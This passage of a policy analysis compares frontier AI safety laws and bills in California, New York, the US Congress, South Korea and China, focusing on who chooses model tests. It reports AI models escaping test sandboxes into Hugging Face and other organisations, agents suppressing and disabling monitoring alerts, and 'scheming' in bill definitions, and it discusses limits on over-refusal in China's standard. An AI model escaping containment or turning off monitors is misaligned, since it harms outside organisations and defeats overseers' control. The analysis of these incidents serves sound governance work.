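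OpenAI also had a reasonable argument that did not depend on grammar, which was that it had classified the model as High as a precaution. If an enforcer treated every cautious classification as proof that the strictest safeguards were due, companies would have a reason to wait for conclusive evidence before classifying a model as dangerous. A better rule would require the safeguards that the framework attaches to a classification, but let the company state in advance which of them apply when the classification is precautionary.

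The attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have acted publicly on the allegation, and the Midas Project cannot itself sue under SB 53, so the question of how to read a framework remains open. Bonta told Reuters the same month that his office was building its own expertise through a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The office would need such expertise to judge whether a technical reading was made in good faith or invented afterwards.

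How it uses that expertise may also matter outside California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the working group behind SB 53.

### When a company rewrites its own yardstick

A company can also avoid breaking a safety commitment by changing it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

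A company that made such a change to its SB 53 framework would have to publish a justification but would not need permission. The justification could be that competitors had not made the same pledge, and the attorney general could not reject it as a bad reason.

The attorney general could, however, act against a false reason. A published justification is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the ban on misleading statements covers it. Suppose the company in the invented case had found 16 successes with the model instead of 12, then raised its limit from two to three and explained that new research supported the higher figure. If internal emails showed that the launch date was the real reason, the company would have broken the rule on statements even though it had complied with the rule on modifications. Without the emails, the attorney general would have little evidence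 beyond the timing.

Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy may not have changed the document that California's attorney general can enforce, because the company had published a separate compliance framework for the state's law in December 2025. Companies have an incentive to keep their more ambitious promises in the voluntary document. They cannot mislead the public about catastrophic risk there either, but they can openly abandon a commitment without giving the state any explanation.

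Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, complained that developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate models, which thresholds justify release and how to disclose incidents. He called these arrangements voluntary, which is no longer quite accurate in California, where a company must follow the framework it publishes. But his complaint still applies to the framework's contents, which the company chooses and can later remove.

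### When the tests caused the harm

Branch was writing about incidents that began with the companies' own evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. These tests created a danger, whereas most debate about testing duties had assumed that a test might miss one.

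SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition has four parts, and the Hugging Face attack fits none of them comfortably:

- *Theft of or tampering with model weights* counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.
- *Harm from a catastrophic risk* requires a single incident on the scale set by the Act's definition, and nothing reported about the attack comes near that.
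- *Loss of control* describes what happened quite well, but the Act again requires death or bodily injury.
- *Deception of the developer* requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last of these is arguable. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so the exception for evaluations designed to provoke deception might not have protected it. It is harder to say whether a model that escapes through a technical weakness has deceived anyone, since it can do so without lying.

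A later finding comes closer to meeting the definition. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The agents were in use rather than in a test, so the exception would not apply, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports to the state are exempt from public records law, so outsiders may not know whether OpenAI filed one. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incidents.

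*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, considers the gap a mistake. SB 1047 would have been wider. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. No one had to have been hurt.

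OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would be more prescriptive than anything now in the Act, because every developer would have to monitor its models regardless of what it had committed to in its framework. Developers would still choose the method.

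In September, the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading AI companies to agree on a common framework for pacing development, with independent verification. They reasoned that the technology would probably move faster than governments could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

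SB 53 can apply to a test through a company's framework as well as through the incident definition. A company must follow its framework, which has to cover the risks of internal use. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) in July that the model involved appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, a level that requires safeguards before development can continue. The founder of the Midas Project agreed. If they were right and OpenAI lacked those safeguards, it could have broken its framework even though it had no incident to report.

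An enforcer would find this harder to investigate than a release. The company publishes no transparency report for a model it has not deployed, so the enforcer would have no report to use in the third step above. The enforcer would have to get the test results from the company, then decide whether they met a threshold that the company had defined in words.

### Suing under older laws

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the breach. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents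 involving the company's models.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, neither brought directly under SB 53. One relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a community. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum. But it also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, remedies that SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide.

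The allegations still overlap with the duties in SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, failed to comply with its own internal policies, and missed signs that its agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. Similar facts could support a case under SB 53's ban on misleading statements or its duty to follow the framework, provided the policies were part of the published framework. The "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so the choice of claims does not rule out relying on SB 53 as well.

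The complaint also shows that a subpoena may produce little information. The state says that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but these incidents are not confirmed cyberattacks.

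OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. These steps are some evidence of good faith since July, but the state's case mostly concerns what the company said and did before then.

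The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court could find OpenAI's assurances misleading without accepting that account of its motives. It would have to compare the assurances with what OpenAI knew about its test environment when the company made them, much as an enforcer would under section 22757.12(e).

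Private groups have made a much larger demand under the same law. Four days before the state sued, several organisations, including Public Citizen, filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which could be a serious obstacle for groups worried mainly about future catastrophes.

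The plaintiffs' complaint relies heavily on the developers' own warnings. It cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that plays down the danger may break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but plaintiffs can quote a frank description in court.

No court had ruled on the state's allegations when IBTimes UK reported them.

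## Leaving the choice of tests to regulators, standards bodies or government evaluators

The state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on what OpenAI said and did, because no California statute told the company which tests to run or how to run them safely. A legislature that doubts its ability to write good tests can let an agency add detail later, refer to a standards body's work, or have the government do the testing, instead of leaving the choice to developers. SB 1047 and New York's amended RAISE Act took small steps in this direction, and several federal proposals go much further.

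### What state agencies could add

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance on preventing critical harms every year from 2027. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the guidance could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the duties in section 22603. Those duties included testing, so the guidance could have covered the tests themselves, for example by recommending a control group in every biology trial or a minimum number of attempts at each hacking task.

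Developers only had to consider this guidance, but a company that skipped a recommended test without a good reason would have found it harder to show reasonable care. The agency could issue binding regulations only on audits and on the computing thresholds that decided which models the bill covered. When it set those thresholds, it had to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm. Developers' test results could therefore have changed which models the bill covered.

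The bill also required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, and the state's own guidance had to be consistent with the Institute's. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the name in the statute would have been out of date within nine months, though a court would probably have applied the clause to the renamed body. The larger problem is that Congress has never formally authorised the Center, as FedScoop notes, so the executive branch can change its name and priorities without a vote. A state that ties its testing rules to federal guidance depends on what the current administration chooses to publish, if anything.

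SB 53 gives state agencies much less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can change them. The Department's review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk or the ten matters that a framework must cover, so it has no formal role in deciding how developers test. The Act's only rule-making power lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. In AGORA's copy, the Act also overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

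New York went further by creating an office with power to make rules in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office could probably require more detail in frameworks, such as how many attempts a company gives a model at each task, because developers already have to describe how they assess risk. A rule ordering every developer to run the same biology trial would be easier to challenge. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could argue that the office cannot use a rule to restore the stricter testing law that the legislature passed in 2025 and then replaced.

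The Illinois emergency management agency can designate a federal regime as equivalent, which could have a similar effect. If Congress required particular tests as well as independent audits, a developer might be able to satisfy Illinois law by meeting those federal requirements.

### Principles first and rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for adding detail to regulation gradually. It contrasts a high-level principle, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with a specific rule, such as a duty to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would best reduce the risk, but enforcing them takes more expertise.

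They recommend that legislators begin with principles, have regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' own expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time. The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

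The first two assumptions still look sound for biology, where the trial by Hong and colleagues could not establish whether the models helped novices. The third is weaker than it was in 2024. Developers probably know most about designing tests for their own models, but the Hugging Face attack showed that they can fail to contain a model under test. Rules on containment might be ready before rules on what tests should measure.

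SB 53 follows only part of this advice. It leaves the details to developers, but the state has no power to inspect their tests routinely, and no agency can turn what it learns into rules. Each move from principles to rules would therefore need a new statute. New York's office could write some rules itself if it hires people who understand the tests and courts interpret its powers broadly.

Delegating power to an agency also has drawbacks. A company that has built its testing programme around a general duty may have to rebuild it when the agency issues its rules. An agency without enough specialists may copy the practices of the largest developer, which would then set the standard for its competitors.

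### Voluntary access for the government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the access can last up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The government's testers would presumably choose which tests to run. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so even if a test showed that a model was dangerous, the order would give the government no power to stop its release.

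Congress has considered putting a similar arrangement into law. Under a text dated 16 June from the House Science Committee (2026), a federal director would set up voluntary agreements with companies to develop or evaluate frontier systems. The text lists jailbreaks, data leaks and attempts to copy a model among the security threats. The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have formally authorised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, and tasked it with evaluating AI systems.

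Voluntary testing is useful when the government knows something the developer does not. A specialist with a security clearance can recognise a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons that a company's own staff would miss, and companies have reason to want that help. But a developer that expects a bad result, or is racing a competitor to release, can decline to take part.

### Tests run by the Energy Department

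Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would have the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, set up an evaluation programme within 90 days. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include the system's code, training data and model weights.

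The Department would choose the tests. The bill requires "standardized and classified testing", with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and methods that match or exceed expected real-world jailbreaks. Independent outsiders would also carry out assessments where feasible. Classification would make it harder for developers to train models to pass the tests, which is a common problem with public benchmarks. It would also prevent outside researchers from checking the quality of the tests.

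The programme must look for a much longer list of outcomes than California's. An "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Testers can give a model the chance to deceive them, but they cannot observe its future effect on employment in a laboratory, so the Department would need economists and forecasts to assess that.

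Nobody could lawfully deploy a covered system without taking part in the programme as required, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. But a bad result would not itself block release. The programme would give the developer a formal report identifying the risks and would develop recommended containment measures and mitigations, which the bill does not require the developer to adopt.

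The results would mainly inform Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to use the test data to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, covering standards, certification and licensing. The programme would also have to propose options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This sequence is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, except that the government would gain experience by testing models itself instead of watching developers do it.

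The bill is also unusual in letting the Department change the tests without asking Congress while requiring Congress to approve, by resolution, any new definition of the systems covered that the Secretary proposes.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a personal blog about security regulation, argued that penalties for withholding information would make the programme regulatory in practice, and that it was certain to become an active regulatory scheme. The prediction is plausible, since recommending permanent rules is one of the programme's purposes. But compulsory testing without a pass mark restricts developers much less than a licence would. The blog also noted that the bill provides no new funding, which could leave the Department without enough testers.

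The bill also does not specify whether a developer has "participated" once it has handed over a model or only once it has received the report. If it must wait for the report, a backlog at the Department could delay releases indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. Storing the weights of many frontier models in one government programme would also create an attractive target for spies, although the nuclear laboratories have long experience of protecting secrets.

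A much wider U.S. Senate bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, also includes the idea. Its sections on an "obligation to participate" and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" have the same titles that Hawley and Blumenthal used.

### Thirty days with the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would attach stronger consequences to a bad test result. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced the bill in September 2026 and formally introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. Developers would have to do this before a model's first release and again after any substantial modification.

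The NSA would review models for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for these reviews in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department. The NSA would have 30 days and could take up to 30 more, which New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes as a single extension.

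Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations after an adverse review before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. S. 2938 has neither rule. Gottheimer's bill would therefore give the NSA much more influence over what developers released, but developers would know how long they might have to wait.

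The time limit would affect the choice of tests. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, or 28 calendar days, which just fits within the first period. The trial by Hong and colleagues took 56 days in the laboratory. Even with the extension, that would leave four days to recruit participants and analyse the results. The NSA would therefore have to rely on benchmarks and red-teaming, or on trials that the developer had already run. If it relied on the developer's trials, the developer would still have chosen some of the most important tests.

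The rule on missed deadlines protects companies from delays at an overloaded agency but could also let dangerous models through. Every substantial modification starts another review, and the number of models above 10^26 operations is likely to grow quickly. A short-staffed NSA could miss deadlines often, and the most complicated models would be the most likely to escape review. Pausing the 30-day deadline while a developer answers questions would help, although the agency might use the pauses to prolong reviews.

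Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His clearance argument is strong for weapons, because a tester may need secret information to tell whether a model's answer would work. The capacity argument also applies to the government, which would need many more specialists than it now has. An agency that also conducts hacking operations might not want to disclose every weakness it found, and the reported account of the bill doesn't cover how much a developer would learn about the reasons for a recommendation.

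### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the choice of tests among developers, private verifiers and the Commerce Department. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to take public comment and set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, and would review them at least yearly. Large developers' first frameworks would be due a year after enactment, about six months after the requirements.

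Those minimum requirements could specify tests, because they must address each matter that a framework covers, including how the developer assesses whether a model has a dangerous capability. The bill separates identifying thresholds from assessing models against them, which avoids SB 53's awkward wording about "assessing thresholds". The Under Secretary could, for instance, require every framework to include red-teaming with the safeguards off. If the Under Secretary wrote only general requirements, developers would still choose the tests.

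The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. California's SB 813 uses the same term for its voluntary scheme, but here verification would be compulsory and would assess whether the framework is adequate as well as whether the company complies with it.

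An applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. Commerce could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier still relying on an outdated benchmark such as Cybench could therefore lose its licence without any new law. A developer could still choose among verifiers with different methods, and might prefer the least demanding. But a verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

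The standard the verifier applies is lower than it may sound. The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and it carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The benefits are 200 times larger, so the mitigation appears acceptable. Suppose also that a $1 million safeguard would halve the chance of damage, reducing the expected loss by $50 million. A developer that left it out would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula, but the bill's definition would allow the omission because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Commerce might close this gap through its minimum requirements for assessments.

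The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and Commerce at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it had responded or would respond to any recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether the response was enough, and that opinion would go to Commerce with the developer's report. A developer that fails to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not expressly penalise a developer that answers the report but refuses to make the corrections, although Commerce could write rules on when corrections become mandatory.

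If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison. No other American measure has as strong a response to a bad result, and the Secretary's power does not depend on what the company promised.

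The threshold for an order could lead to litigation. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act whenever such a risk exists now, even if no disaster is close. A court might give "imminent" more weight, and it could set aside a final order it found arbitrary.

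The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, but the Secretary would have to apply any relevant published ones before making the finding needed for a final order. This would make decisions more predictable for developers. It would also give the Secretary a reason to publish few methods, because each one would limit later decisions.

Two definitions would also change what developers look for. The biology and weapons route covers "assistance that is not publicly available", while SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance". The route also includes cyber weapons, so developers would again have reason to measure how far a model helps human hackers. Losing control of a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which covers the Hugging Face attack much more clearly than California's definition does.

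As introduced, the bill's ban on new state duties would include any duty to disclose the results, methods, benchmarks or thresholds of catastrophic-risk testing. If Commerce wrote weak rules, New York's new office could not make up for them unless Congress adopted the changes in Trahan's November outline. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

The FRONTIER Act could also conflict with Gottheimer's bill. The Act would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to the section setting that limit. If Congress passed both bills without adding such a reference, the NSA's recommendations might be unenforceable in the most dangerous cases.

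### Who picks the tests and what follows

| Measure | Who picks the tests | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, after considering state and federal guidance | A ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | The developer | Whatever its framework promises |
| RAISE Act as amended | The developer, subject to any rules from the new office | Whatever its framework promises |
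| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Government testers, if the developer agrees to take part | Nothing compulsory |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | A report with recommendations; the developer may still release |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under Commerce regulations | The developer must generally follow the recommendations before release |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The developer, above a federal minimum | Whatever its framework promises, or an emergency order |
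| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | A verifier chosen by the developer, with methods approved by Commerce | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order |

The next Congress will have more proposals of this kind. Crowell & Moring expects its new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, though the outcome is uncertain under a Republican president. Wiener, who won a House seat in November, wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines for violations, which would go well beyond the law he wrote for California. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes an independent AI safety agency, which would be harder for a president to redirect than the Commerce Department but would take longer to set up.

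### South Korea: a duty in statute and the method by notice

South Korea has already enacted a version of the approach that sets principles first and rules later. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life of any AI system whose training passes a computing threshold. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The statute leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American state laws.

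Article 32 also requires the minister to set out by public notice how companies must carry out these duties. Without a new law from the National Assembly, the ministry can therefore require specific tests, such as a particular kind of red-teaming, and later replace them. No California agency has this power under SB 53.

The Act does not ban the release of a model that performs badly in testing. The ministry can investigate a breach and order the company to correct it, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. So far, developers have had much more reason to worry about their reputation and their relations with the ministry than about the penalty.

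### China: question banks and pass rates

China has published numerical thresholds that a model must meet, which American legislators have avoided doing. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It is formally a technical guide rather than a law, but companies use it for the security assessment they submit when registering a public chatbot with the authorities. A recommended national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on it.

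The 2024 document lists 31 security risks, which include inciting subversion of state power, discrimination, infringing copyright and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. It must also build two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. The main pass marks are:

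| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to the general question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90 per cent |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 per cent |

Without the last row, a company could pass the refusal test with a model that refused nearly everything. Any American rule that required models to refuse questions about weapons would need a similar limit, or developers might make their models refuse ordinary chemistry homework questions to be safe.

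The samples are also large enough to make the pass marks statistically meaningful. A model that truly gave acceptable answers 87 per cent of the time would reach 90 per cent on 1,000 random questions only about once in 400 attempts. The hypothetical biology trial with 80 novices could not distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one nearly as well. A regulator can demand a thousand chatbot questions because each takes little work, whereas each additional person in a laboratory trial takes weeks.

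The provider writes the questions or pays for them, and may conduct the assessment itself. The standard sets how many questions each category needs, but not how difficult they must be. A company could meet every figure with blunt questions that any model would refuse, even if its model might answer the same request disguised as a story. The standard recommends updating the question bank monthly, which helps only if the new questions are harder.

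This is the box-ticking that Schuett and colleagues expect from specific rules. The published numbers did not give companies complete certainty either. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) reported that officials also tested models with their own questions. An employee of one Hangzhou company said that it failed at first, was not clearly told why, and took months to get approval. In practice, the company had to satisfy the official's judgement as well as the published standard.

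The numbers measure what a chatbot says on subjects the Chinese government wants to control, and most of those subjects have little to do with mass casualties. Under the same document, providers should also pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons. It gives no question count or pass rate for any of these.
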